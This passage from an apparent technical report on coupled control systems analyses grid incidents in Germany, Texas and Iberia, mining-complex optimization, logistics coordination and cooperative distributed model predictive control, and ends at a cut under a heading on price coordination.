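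The government made the retrofit compulsory in 2012. pv magazine (2014) reported that 200,000 retrofits were complete by August 2014, and that the work was delayed because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. NS Energy gives a later count of about 400,000 systems to change. It adds that the analysis found a similar problem at low frequency, where other small generators shared a cut-off at 49.5 Hz and would disconnect just when the grid was short of power. The gradual response has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that it has helped to stabilize the frequency in real incidents.

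### Gas and electricity in Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the missed coupling was between the gas and electricity industries. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and many of the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity.

Early on February 15, 2021, during extreme cold, power stations were failing faster than the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the Texas grid, could replace their output. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT began ordering load shedding, cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. At one point its operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting on low frequency, which could have blacked out the entire grid. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. These figures come from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the inquiry by the federal energy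 regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to shed load, but the cuts caused a problem by taking power from gas production and processing facilities. ERCOT decides how many megawatts to cut, and local transmission and distribution companies choose the circuits, sparing those that serve customers on a critical list, such as hospitals and police stations. Most of the gas facilities in the inquiry's survey were not on such a list. ERCOT had not expected load shedding to cut their power, because it does not carry out the cuts itself. The state's application form for critical status may have discouraged gas producers from applying, because it excluded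 "field services" until it was revised in March 2021.

Suppose a circuit that draws 5 MW supplies a gas plant that fuels a 300 MW power station. Cutting the circuit reduces a power shortage by 5 MW at once, and the company that made the cut would see it as a success, even though it may increase the shortage by 300 MW some hours later, when the gas in the pipeline runs low.

This loop made an existing gas shortage worse, but its contribution is easy to overstate. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60% had failed or lost output before any load shedding began. Freezing and other weather effects caused 58% of the decline in gas production over the whole event, while loss of power caused 23.5% (21.5% in another passage of the inquiry's report). Nobody knows how much of the power loss share came from load shedding, because ice and storms were also bringing down power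 lines. The share of the decline in gas processing caused by power loss rose from 15% on February 14 to 21% on February 17. That rise is consistent with the loop worsening the shortage, but the figures don't separate load shedding from storm damage.

Breaking the loop hardly required a wider objective. ERCOT already had every reason to keep gas-fired generators running, and the local companies already spared customers they knew to be critical, but they lacked the information to recognize the gas facilities as critical. Two transmission operators in the neighboring Southwest Power Pool's region contacted gas companies during the storm and either spared the companies' circuits or confirmed that the facilities had their own generators. An inquiry into a 2011 cold spell had already named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads.

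A second coupling linked two safety measures, manual power cuts and automatic disconnection. ERCOT must reserve at least 25% of its load for automatic disconnection, which acts if the frequency drops too fast for people to respond. The manual cuts were so large that companies ran short of other circuits to rotate outages among and had to use some of the reserved ones. This kept the grid running at that moment but left less protection against another sudden drop.

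Texas kept gas and electricity under separate control and relied mainly on information and local rules to fix the problem. Senate Bill 3, signed in June 2021, requires a map of the electricity supply chain, which a committee updates every year, and rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, so utilities don't keep the power on for a well that will freeze anyway. The law also requires power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* recommended barring critical gas facilities from demand response, in which customers agree to use less electricity when supply is short.

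### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the outage as the first blackout of its kind in Europe and the continent's most severe in more than 20 years. The grid's main automatic defenses responded to low frequency, so they were little help.

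Operators control voltage through reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth, without doing useful work, as coils and capacitors on an alternating-current grid charge and discharge. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that this control has to be local because sending a lot of reactive power over a long distance requires a larger voltage difference between the two ends than the grid can tolerate. Power lines also absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and can produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when power flows fall.

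Spain relied on several means of control, each with a weakness:

- Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously. Only ten were providing this service, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, and few of them were in the southwest, where most of the solar and wind capacity was. Some did not follow the required values closely enough. The rules demanded a match 75% of the time, did not specify how quickly the plants had to respond, and imposed no financial penalty.
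- Solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. If output fell, absorption fell too, whatever the voltage was doing.
- Operators switched shunt reactors by hand. These are large coils that absorb reactive power. Capacitors, which produce it, also needed manual switching.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which voltage, frequency and power flows swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France followed a shared protocol and calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. These steps also reduced the load on individual lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected and the voltage was still within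 limits, but it then began to rise quickly.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on high voltage, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar power |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind power disconnects across five provinces |
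| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage for the remaining plants, so more of them disconnected. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and neither the transmission operator nor the local networks could monitor them. When the frequency finally fell, automatic load shedding cut off customers as designed. This raised the voltage further, because those customers had also been absorbing reactive power. But Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Heavy spinning generators provide inertia, which resists changes in frequency. According to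 the final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with Europe either.

A plant's overvoltage protection protects that plant's equipment. Neither this protection nor the plants' fixed power factor settings took account of the voltage at neighboring plants. Some plants also had protection settings below the legal limits, and Digital Substation (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage.

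Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors and capacitors had worked properly but could not replace the continuous control that certain generators were required to provide. The ENTSO-E panel faulted several parties and did not assign legal responsibility. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, but it had published no results when Bialek wrote in August. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) reports that some plant owners had no recordings of their disconnections, and that the panel could not always establish the exact order of events.

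Better information alone would probably not have been enough. pv magazine reports that operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what the generators supplied. If they had seen it, they might have acted earlier in the morning. But once the cascade began, they had little more than a minute, and connecting a reactor by hand took too long. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

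A better local rule could have supplied some of that reserve from equipment Spain already had. In voltage control mode, a solar plant measures the voltage at its own connection and absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises. Portugal already required plants larger than 1 MW to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18. This suggests that the rule helped, but Portugal also had a tighter voltage limit, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect. The rule also did not prevent Portugal's grid from collapsing once the much larger Spanish system did.

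The panel mostly recommended changes to local equipment and rules, which Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) lists. The panel said generators should use voltage control mode wherever possible, and shunt reactors should switch automatically. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France already can. Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. Grid operators should check generators' protection settings, and small solar systems should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. The panel also wanted operators to have real-time data on their reactive power margins, and defense plans that respond to fast voltage changes as well as to low frequency. These recommendations are voluntary, but Spain had already started on the first in October 2025, when Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage. Further rules followed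 in 2026.

### What does each controller do when the others are at their limits?

Checking the N-1 criterion would not have revealed these couplings, since the Iberian grid met it on the morning of the blackout, according to Digital Substation. A reviewer also needs to ask what each controller does when all the others are at their limits, with the stock gone, the reserve in use, the valve fully open or the operator yet to flip the switch.

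A reviewer can list every threshold at which a controller changes its behavior and, for each one, add up the responses of all the controllers that share it. In Germany, the sum was 9 GW and the reserve was 3 GW, so a reviewer could tell that the combined response was too large without a blackout or a detailed simulation.

The direction of a response matters as much as its size. When a German inverter disconnected at 50.2 Hz, it lowered the frequency, which helped unless too many inverters did so together. When a Spanish solar plant disconnected because of high voltage, it raised the voltage further, so even a small group of plants could set off the next one. The direction can also reverse over time. Cutting power to a Texas gas plant relieved the grid for a while but then deprived the grid's generators of fuel, so the cut would have passed a test that covered only the first few minutes.

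Asking the same question about supply chains reveals a problem that the bullwhip formula doesn't include. Suppose a supplier has 80 units left and two retailers need 50 each. If the supplier divides the stock in proportion to orders, each retailer gets 40 when both order what they need. But if one orders 100 and the other orders 50, the first gets about 53. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and the supplier may expand production for demand that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues list this behavior as one of the five main causes of the bullwhip effect. Sharing final sales data would help the supplier recognize the exaggeration, but a different rationing rule, such as one based on past sales, would remove much of the reason for it.

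A reviewer should test the settings in the field, because the actual system may differ from the one described in the rules. In Spain, some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and local network operators had no production data for solar systems smaller than 1 MW. The ENTSO-E panel recommends investigating every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation. These small incidents can reveal a wrong setting when only one plant's output is lost and the rest of the grid can still absorb the loss.

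## Estimating what joint optimization would gain

Joint optimization may gain little even when two subsystems are strongly coupled, because the people who run them may already account for the coupling. In the earlier example of a mine and a mill, the 29% saving was relative to a mine that blasted as little as possible. If the blasting manager had already talked to the mill and raised the blasting effort to 1.8, the total cost would have been 1.8²/2 + 8/1.8 = 6.06 dollars per tonne, and joint optimization would have saved only 1% with the same coupling.

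Every estimate of the gain depends on the baseline used for comparison. Many estimates also include gains from better software or data, which a designer could often get without widening any optimizer's objective.

### One plan for a whole mining complex

A long-term mine plan divides the deposit into blocks, often hundreds of thousands of them. It sets the year for mining each block and whether the block goes to a mill, a stockpile or a waste dump. Planners usually outline the final pit first, divide it into stages, schedule the blocks within each stage, and then choose how to use stockpiles and where to set the cut-off grade, the lowest metal content worth processing. Goodfellow and Dimitrakopoulos (2017), in *Simultaneous Stochastic Optimization of Mining Complexes and Mineral Value Chains*, object that this treats a connected system as a series of separate problems. They also object to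 assigning each block a dollar value at the start, as if the plant would process it alone.

Their nickel example shows why a block's value depends on other blocks. The plant needs feed with 1.5 to 1.8 times as much silica as magnesia. A block with a ratio of 2.2 and another with a ratio of 1.2 are both unsuitable alone, but if they contain the same amount of magnesia, the mixture has a ratio of 1.7. Each block's value therefore depends on whether the other is available at the same time, but planners assign the values before deciding that.

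Simultaneous stochastic optimization puts extraction, blending, stockpiling, processing and transport into one model, and also allows for geological uncertainty. Drill holes sample only a small part of a deposit, so geologists simulate many versions of it that all fit the samples. With 20 versions of each of two mines, the model has 400 equally likely scenarios. It then makes three sets of decisions:

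- The year in which to extract each block is the same in every scenario, because nobody knows yet which scenario is closest to the truth.
- The destination of each group of blocks with similar chemistry is also the same in every scenario, although a block can belong to different groups in different scenarios.
- The amounts that stockpiles and plants send onward can vary between scenarios, because by then the operators will know what the mine has dug up.

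For each scenario, the model adds up the following over all years t, and it maximizes the average across scenarios:

Vₜ − c⁺dₜ⁺ − c⁻dₜ⁻

Here Vₜ is the cash flow in year t, discounted to its value today, and the sum of these values is the net present value, or NPV. The operation exceeds a target, such as the mill's annual feed, by dₜ⁺ tonnes or misses it by dₜ⁻ tonnes, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the penalties per tonne. The penalties favor a plan that feeds the mill steadily in most scenarios over one that does very well in some and leaves the mill short of ore in others.

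Goodfellow and Dimitrakopoulos tested the method on a copper–gold mine, using 35 simulated versions of the deposit. They compared three plans: one produced step by step with widely used commercial software, one from the joint model using the average of the 35 versions, and one from the joint model using all 35.

The second plan had an NPV 13.8% higher than the first and kept the mine open for an extra year. This figure comes closest to isolating the gain from joint optimization because both plans used the averaged deposit, although they also came from different search methods. On the simulated deposits, the third plan's NPV was 6.6% higher than the second's. Its median NPV over those deposits was 22.6% higher than the first plan's forecast for the averaged deposit. Because that comparison mixes the two bases, it differs from the 21.3% obtained by compounding the two smaller gains.

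In the nickel example, the plan based on the averaged deposit met the plant's limits for that deposit but often broke them on the simulated deposits. The plan that allowed for uncertainty kept within the important limits, and its NPV was 3% higher than the first plan's forecast NPV. That 3% is hard to interpret, since the first plan would not have delivered the feed its forecast assumed.

The gain from allowing for uncertainty isn't always this large. In *Mine Plan Risk Assessment and Grade Uncertainty Characterization Using Geostatistical Conditional Simulation*, Hoerger and Dagdelen (2025) evaluated many plans for the McLaughlin gold mine against the same set of simulated deposits.

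| Strategy | Mean NPV, $ million |
|---|---|
| Best constant cut-off grade | 1,425 |
| Variable cut-off grade | 1,496 |
| Variable cut-off grade and a stockpile | 1,578 |
| Variable cut-off grade, a stockpile and leaching | 1,727 |

Adding the stockpile raised the NPV by 5.5%, and adding leaching, which dissolves metal out of lower-grade ore, raised it by another 9.4%. But with a stockpile, plans that ignored uncertainty had NPVs within 0.5% of the plan that included it. The plans were nearly identical because the main limit was how fast the pit could be deepened. The NPV forecast using one conventional model of the deposit was much lower than the NPV the resulting plan achieved in the common test. Comparing only the forecasts would have attributed to stochastic optimization a gain that mostly came from the forecasting method.

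Poor execution could also cancel the gain. If the pit deepened by six benches a year instead of eight, the NPV would fall by about 5%, which is roughly what the stockpile had added.

### Finding a joint plan in minutes

A joint model is useful only if someone can solve it. A mine with 213,003 blocks and eight periods has about 1.7 million yes-or-no extraction decisions, not counting decisions about destinations. *Learning to Schedule Heuristics for the Simultaneous Stochastic Optimization of Mining Complexes* (Yaakoubi and Dimitrakopoulos, 2022) uses a search method that starts from a random plan and repeatedly changes it, choosing from 38 kinds of change. One kind moves a block to an earlier year, together with any blocks above it that would be in the way. Another sends a group of similar blocks to a different destination.

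The search keeps every change that improves the plan. It also keeps some that make the plan worse, to avoid getting stuck at a plan that no single small change can improve. It accepts fewer of these worsening changes over time. The basic version chooses among the 38 kinds of change by how much each has recently improved the plan per second of computing. The learned version adds a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that predicts which kinds will work best next.

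Yaakoubi and Dimitrakopoulos compared the search with CPLEX, a standard commercial solver, on three small test cases. They gave CPLEX an easier problem, the linear relaxation, which allows a plan to extract a fraction of a block. Its best value is an upper limit on the value of any real plan. The search times below are averages for reaching a plan within 1% of that limit.

| Test case | Blocks | Basic search | Best learned search | CPLEX, easier problem |
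|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copper mine | 14,952 | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 35 hours |
| Two mines | 3,237 | 65 minutes | 29 minutes | 108 hours |
| Two mines and a stockpile | 7,017 | 118 minutes | 53 minutes | 140 hours |

Most of the speedup over CPLEX came from the basic search, and learning then roughly halved the remaining time. Yaakoubi and Dimitrakopoulos report that learning saved 30–45% of the time across all their experiments. Training took 12 to 16 hours, so it is worthwhile mainly for planners who solve many similar problems. A network trained on one mine also worked well on the others, which made the training more useful.

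For the mine with 213,003 blocks, CPLEX could not solve even the easier problem in four weeks, so nobody knows how far the search's plans are from the best possible one. They can only be compared with the best plan from several attempts. With the same running time, the learned search found a plan with 2–3% more cash flow than the basic search.

An imperfect search can eliminate the advantage of a wider objective. If the best joint plan is worth 5% more than the best separate plans, but the search only finds a joint plan worth 6% less than the best one, the operation would do better to solve the smaller problems well. A fair estimate therefore compares the joint plan the software can actually find with separate plans found by an equally good search.

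Researchers are trying to make such plans more practical. At a 2026 Optimization Days session in Montreal, *Digitalization and Intelligent Production Planning Systems Transforming Industrial Mining Complexes*, Balboa Espinoza and Dimitrakopoulos presented a method that schedules production and assigns shovels together, then tests each schedule in a detailed simulator of the mine. Luo and Dimitrakopoulos used large language models to write and improve rules for dispatching trucks, with promising preliminary results.

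### Mine-to-mill results

Mine-to-mill programs cover a shorter part of the chain, from blasting to grinding, and deal more with day-to-day settings than with the order of extraction. In a recent study, Nobahar and colleagues at the University of Adelaide simulated more than three million scenarios. They varied the spacing and diameter of the blast holes, the density of the explosive and other settings, and followed the results through screening, crushing, stockpiling and grinding. They then trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the results. These models predict results with over 90% accuracy and are fast enough to compare many options.

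The cost curve is U-shaped for both mill load and mill speed, so a controller that pushes either one to its limit makes grinding more expensive. The training data came from a simulator, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the simulator matches a particular mine's rock. A site would still need to check the predicted saving with a trial.

Estimates from real operations vary widely. IIMP, the Peruvian institute of mining engineers, published a text for the 2026 World Mining Congress that reports typical increases of 5–30% in mill throughput, with little or no new equipment. The low end applies to sites that were already well optimized. Later work on separating the metal commonly recovers another 1–5%. But Boston Consulting Group's *AI reshapes the fundamentals of value creation* (2026) puts the throughput gain from optimizing the mine-to-mill process over the past decade at 2–5%.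 For a mill that grinds 50,000 tonnes a day, the two throughput estimates span 1,000 to 15,000 extra tonnes a day.

The IIMP text bases its range on work by Valery and colleagues, and Valery is a consultant in this field. The lower range comes from Boston Consulting Group, which also sells advice to mining companies, so neither source is disinterested. The IIMP text refers to hundreds of published case studies, but companies and consultants have more reason to publish successes than failures. A gain above 5% is plausible for a mine that has never coordinated blasting with grinding, but 2–5% seems a safer starting assumption for one that has done so for years.

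### The Hunter Valley coal chain

In the Hunter Valley, the gain comes from coordinating the separate companies that run the mines, track, trains and port terminals. Boland and colleagues report that coal comes from more than 30 loading points up to 450 km inland, on about 22,000 train trips a year, and leaves on about 1,400 ships. In August 2009 the companies' joint logistics team became an independent company, the Hunter Valley Coal Chain Coordinator, meant to raise its members' earnings through central planning.

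Maintenance was an obvious place to start because it can take up to 15% of the system's capacity, and each track owner or terminal operator draws up its own schedule with little information about the others'. In the earlier example, doing one of three track repairs during the terminal's fifteen-hour shutdown cut the chain's loss from 30 hours to 25. Doing all three then would cut it to 15 hours, but this may be impossible if a specially qualified crew has to rest between shifts.

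The saving in this example is 17% of the lost hours, but a smaller share of output. If all the work is done in one 168-hour week, the hours available for moving coal rise from 138 to 143, or 3.6%. Over a whole year with hundreds of jobs, even a 1% gain would be about 1.4 million tonnes of coal.

The coordinator first estimated the effects of maintenance with a spreadsheet. In 2010 it replaced the spreadsheet with its own software, which could evaluate a schedule but not improve one. It then worked with the University of Newcastle on two programs, which were in use for planning by 2013. The Maintenance Optimiser looks for better dates for maintenance jobs. Planners generally accept moves of up to seven days, but major track closures keep their dates. The Capacity Evaluator calculates how much coal the chain can deliver under a given schedule. It divides the year into periods in which no job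 starts or ends, so the capacity of every track and machine is constant within each period. It then finds the flows that maximize the total delivered, usually in less than a minute.

In testing, this objective always had many equally good solutions. Suppose two producers each have 60,000 tonnes ready, but the track they share can carry only 100,000. Sending 60,000 from the first and 40,000 from the second gives the same total as the reverse, so both plans are equally good under the objective, even though the producers care which is chosen. Small changes in the input data could switch the program to a very different solution, with different stock levels and daily flows into each terminal. The objective did not include the companies' contracts, which set out how much coal they expected to move through each part of the system.

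Boland and colleagues added targets for the proportions. If yⱼ is the day's flow through terminal j and pⱼ is the share it should have, the program measures the excess

μⱼ = max(0, yⱼ − pⱼ × total flow)

and tries to keep the sum of these excesses small. With target shares of 60% and 40%, a day on which the terminals receive 70,000 and 30,000 tonnes has an excess of 10,000. The same percentages on a day with only 20,000 tonnes give an excess of 2,000. Normal days therefore count for more than days when maintenance has already disrupted the flow, as the coordinator wanted.

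The program first finds the maximum throughput. It then finds the highest throughput at which the proportions are exactly right, which is much lower, and calculates the smallest total excess at several levels in between. In a test with the plans for 2012, which included 1,244 maintenance jobs, the average deviation for one set of three flows fell from 3.30% to 1.73% with no loss of throughput. This was possible because the first version of the program had left the division of the coal among contract holders to chance.

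### Delivery routes at UPS

UPS's route optimizer, ORION, is probably the best-known example from logistics, but much of its gain did not come from a wider objective. Holland, Levis and colleagues, who worked on the system, described it in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017). ORION gives each of about 55,000 US drivers an efficient order for the day's stops, while keeping the route reasonably similar from day to day. It cost more than $295 million to build and introduce, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year. Over about 250 working days a year, the expected saving is $22 to $29 per driver per day.

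ORION's baseline was the routes that drivers already followed. It planned one driver's stops at a time and took the packages in the van as given, so its results show how much a better search can gain within a narrow boundary. A wider objective would also cover which driver takes which package, and a still wider one would include when the warehouse loads the vans or which delivery times the company offers. A company should estimate the value of each extension separately, starting from routes that are already good. Otherwise the initial gain from better routing will make every later extension look profitable.

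### Electricity markets

In power grids, a wider boundary saves money mostly by replacing power from expensive plants in one area with power from cheaper plants in another. Suppose area A needs another 100 MW, which would cost $60 per megawatt-hour from its own plants. Area B has spare capacity at $25 per megawatt-hour, and the line between them can carry 80 MW. Using the full line saves 80 × $35 = $2,800 an hour. But if traders would have sent 50 MW anyway, a joint market adds only the last 30 MW and saves $1,050 an hour.

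The Western Energy Imbalance Market, which California's grid operator opened in 2014, works this way across much of the western United States. Utilities keep control of their own grids and offer plants to the market, which adjusts their output every few minutes. By the end of 2024, the operator's estimate of cumulative benefits had passed $6 billion. The operator calculates this figure by comparing the actual dispatch with a hypothetical one in which each area covers its own last-minute imbalances without new transfers between areas. Trades the utilities had already scheduled appear in both, so they don't count toward the benefits.

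European market coupling does something similar a day ahead. A single algorithm matches bids from many countries and decides at the same time how to use the lines between them. Under the older system, traders often had to buy space on a line before they knew the prices at both ends, and power sometimes flowed from the more expensive country to the cheaper one. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, estimated in 2022 that cross-border electricity trade had brought benefits of €34 billion in 2021, compared with isolated national markets. That figure overstates the gain from the joint algorithm. European countries traded electricity long before coupling, so most of the sum is the value of having any trade at all, in a year when gas prices were very high.

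### Checking an estimate before acting on it

A reviewer should first find the bottleneck. If a mill can grind 10% more ore but the railway is already full, the extra product ends up on a stockpile and sales don't change. The Hunter Valley program counts only coal that reaches the end of the chain, so it doesn't count a larger stockpile as a gain. Joint optimization raises output most when decisions in several subsystems affect the same bottleneck, as blasting and grinding both affect a mill's capacity. If only one subsystem's decisions affect the bottleneck, a better local controller may achieve nearly as much.

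Percentages also depend on what the analyst divides by. In the McLaughlin study, the plan with leaching was worth 9% more than the plan with only a stockpile. Hoerger and Dagdelen point out that subtracting a capital cost of $750 million from both plans would raise this figure to 18%, although the difference in dollars would still be $149 million. It is therefore safer to compare gains in dollars or tonnes, after subtracting the cost of building and maintaining the joint system.

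The NPV gains for mining complexes all come from models and can't be checked directly, because a deposit can be mined only once. Measured gains have a different weakness, which is that other conditions change between the two measurements. Suppose a mill's throughput rises from 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes an hour after a mine-to-mill program, but softer ore alone would have raised it to 2,120. The program then gained about 4%, not 10%. Where settings are easy to reverse, operators can alternate between the old and new ones every few days and compare the results for similar ore. Each period has to be long enough for the rock already in the stockpile to pass through, or the analyst will credit the new settings with results from ore blasted under the old ones.

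The consultants, software developers and market operators who report the figure often have a stake in it. They usually also have the best data, so ignoring them would leave very little evidence. A reviewer can ask them for the baseline, the raw measurements and the results from sites where the program failed. If the old practice was poor, the reviewer can also ask what it would cost to improve it locally, and credit the wider objective only with the gain beyond that improvement.

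## Choosing between one optimizer and coordinated local controllers

Separate controllers can also achieve gains from joint optimization. In the earlier example of a mine and a mill, the blasting manager alone could have chosen the level of effort that was best for both, given a wider objective or a suitable payment from the mill. A designer can therefore compare several architectures, some of which capture most of the gain while leaving each controller in charge of its own equipment.

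### Four ways to control two coupled units

Suppose two units each have a controller. Controller 1 sets the input u₁ and is responsible for the output y₁, and controller 2 does the same with u₂ and y₂. Each input affects the neighbor's output more than its own:

y₁ = u₁ + 1.2u₂

y₂ = 1.2u₁ + u₂

Everything starts at 0, and both outputs should be 1.

Under decentralized control, each controller ignores the other and treats any unexpected change as an outside disturbance. Each raises its input to 1 to reach a target output of 1, but both outputs jump to 2.2. Each controller then compensates for a disturbance of 1.2 by cutting its input to −0.2, and both outputs fall to −0.44. The next adjustment raises both outputs to 2.73, and the distance from the target grows by 20% at every step.

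Under noncooperative control, both controllers have the two equations and exchange plans before they act, but each still tries only to bring its own output to target. Controller 1 plans u₁ = 1. Controller 2 responds with u₂ = −0.2, which would put y₂ exactly on target and leave y₁ short by 0.24. After controller 1 corrects this and controller 2 responds again, y₁ is short by 0.35, and a round later by 0.50. The error grows by a factor of 1.44 per round, even though both controllers have full information. Setting both inputs to 1/2.2 = 0.4545 would put both outputs on target. This plan is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither controller could do better by changing only its own input, but the successive adjustments move away from it.

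Under cooperative control, each controller still moves only its own input, but it minimizes the common squared error, (y₁ − 1)² + (y₂ − 1)². For a given u₂, the best choice is u₁ = (2.2 − 2.4u₂)/2.44, and the formula for u₂ is the same with the inputs swapped. After one round, the inputs are 0.902 and 0.015 and the outputs are 0.92 and 1.10, which removes 99% of the initial squared error. Both inputs then slowly approach 0.4545, halving their distance from it about every 21 rounds. This slow convergence does little harm here, because raising one input by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes each output by only 0.02.

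A central optimizer solves both equations together and immediately sets both inputs to 0.4545. Swapping the inputs between the controllers would also have stopped the divergence, as the original pairing's negative relative gain suggests.

The cooperative controllers succeed with the same information and authority as the noncooperative ones. A designer can therefore widen a controller's objective without giving it control over another unit's valves.

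### Proofs and simulations

*Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rawlings and Stewart, 2007) shows that the divergence in this example is one of several possible results. Controllers that share plans but keep their own objectives may settle near the joint optimum, settle far from it, or fail to settle even when an equilibrium lies close to that optimum. In simulations of a distillation column and of a reactor with a separator, both decentralized and noncooperative control were unstable. In a third example, both worked but cost almost twice as much as central control. Cooperative control was stable in all three. With ten rounds of exchange per time step, it cost within about 1% of central control. With one round, the extra cost ranged from 6% for the reactor to 269% for the distillation column, so the number of rounds a plant needs depends heavily on its couplings.

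Stewart, Venkat and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative distributed model predictive control*, proved that the cooperative version works. In each round, every controller takes the others' latest plans as fixed and calculates the plan for its own inputs that is best for the whole plant. It then moves only part of the way from its previous plan to the new one. The partial move is necessary because all the controllers calculate at the same time. If two of them detect a shortage of 10 tonnes, each may plan to supply all 10, but if each goes only halfway, together they supply the right amount.

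The plant's cost function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a weighted average of several improved plans can't have a higher cost than the plan they started from. The predicted cost never rises from one round to the next, and it converges to the optimum a single central optimizer would find. The controllers can also stop after any number of rounds and still keep the plant stable, which matters when a valve must be set within a second. The proof assumes a linear model and separate limits on each controller's inputs, but the couplings can be of any strength.

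Stewart and colleagues also simulated all four architectures on a plant with two reactors and a separator that sends part of its output back to the first reactor. They tested each architecture by changing the target for the product's composition.

| Architecture | Effects in each controller's model | Cost minimized | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Own inputs only | Own unit's | 185 |
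| Noncooperative | Own and other units' inputs | Own unit's | 4.69 |
| Cooperative, 1 round | Own and other units' inputs | Whole plant's | 3.12 |
| Cooperative, 10 rounds | Own and other units' inputs | Whole plant's | 1.94 |
| Central | All inputs | Whole plant's | 1.76 |

Most of the improvement over decentralized control came from better information. Widening the objective closed 54% of the remaining gap between noncooperative and central control in one round and 94% in ten rounds.

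*Integration of control theory and scheduling methods for supply chain management* (Subramanian, Rawlings and colleagues, 2011) uses two water tanks to show how controllers with separate objectives can destabilize a shared system. Each tank has a cheap outlet that sends water to the other tank and an expensive one that drains it from the system. The second tank's cheap outlet also brings extra water into the first. Both levels start at 7 and should fall to 3. With separate objectives, each controller uses its cheap outlet to send water to the other tank. More water enters on every cycle, and the system becomes unstable even though the controllers share their plans. With a common objective, they use the expensive outlets enough to keep the levels stable.

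Subramanian and colleagues then simulated a manufacturer and a retailer facing a constant demand of 8 units per period. Even with constant demand, decentralized control produced a bullwhip effect, with large swings in orders and stock. Sharing plans made the swings much smaller. Combining shared plans with a suitable ordering rule removed the swings but left stocks away from their targets. Cooperative and central control settled faster. The earlier proof didn't cover this supply chain, so Subramanian and colleagues developed a version that works for any linear system a central controller can stabilize, again as long as the controllers' limits are separate.

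All these results come from simulations in which the controllers had accurate models, which favors architectures that rely on accurate models. Pannocchia cites later work showing that well-designed cooperative control is robust to disturbances and measurement errors in the same way as central control, though a badly wrong model would be a problem for both.

### Why plants seldom install a central controller

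Stewart and colleagues report that objections to central control of a whole plant are often organizational rather than computational. Because every unit depends on the one controller, central control is hard to coordinate and maintain. For example, adding a pump in one unit may mean revising and retesting a model that every other unit relies on.

Central control is common within individual process units, where Rawlings and Stewart note that a single predictive controller has largely replaced sets of simple loops, particularly in the economically important units. The objections to central control are stronger in supply chains, because the parts may belong to different firms with conflicting objectives. Subramanian and colleagues add that information sharing may be imperfect and that the failure of a central decision-maker could be catastrophic for the whole chain.

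Cooperative control avoids some of these difficulties because a plant can keep its local controllers and change only the objectives and models inside them. Rawlings and Stewart suggest storing several settings, from fully separate to fully cooperative, so that engineers can switch between them. But the basic form of cooperative control requires every controller to communicate with every other. Where material flows in one direction, a controller needs information only from the units directly upstream and downstream. Many plants have recycle streams, which return material to an earlier unit and make it harder to limit communication in this way.

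Shared limits cause a different problem. Suppose two mills share 10 MW of power, and each megawatt earns $3 an hour in mill A and $5 in mill B. If each mill uses 5 MW, they earn $40 an hour together, while giving all the power to B would earn $50. But B can't take more power until A gives some up, and if A acts first, the total falls. Two cooperative controllers that each change only their own mill's power therefore stay stuck at $40. Pannocchia explains that getting stuck doesn't threaten stability, although the lost performance may matter. Stewart and colleagues solve the problem by letting both controllers propose values for the shared quantities, so either one can propose moving power from A to B in a single step. This slightly widens each controller's authority. Another solution is to put a price on the shared resource.

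### Coordination by price

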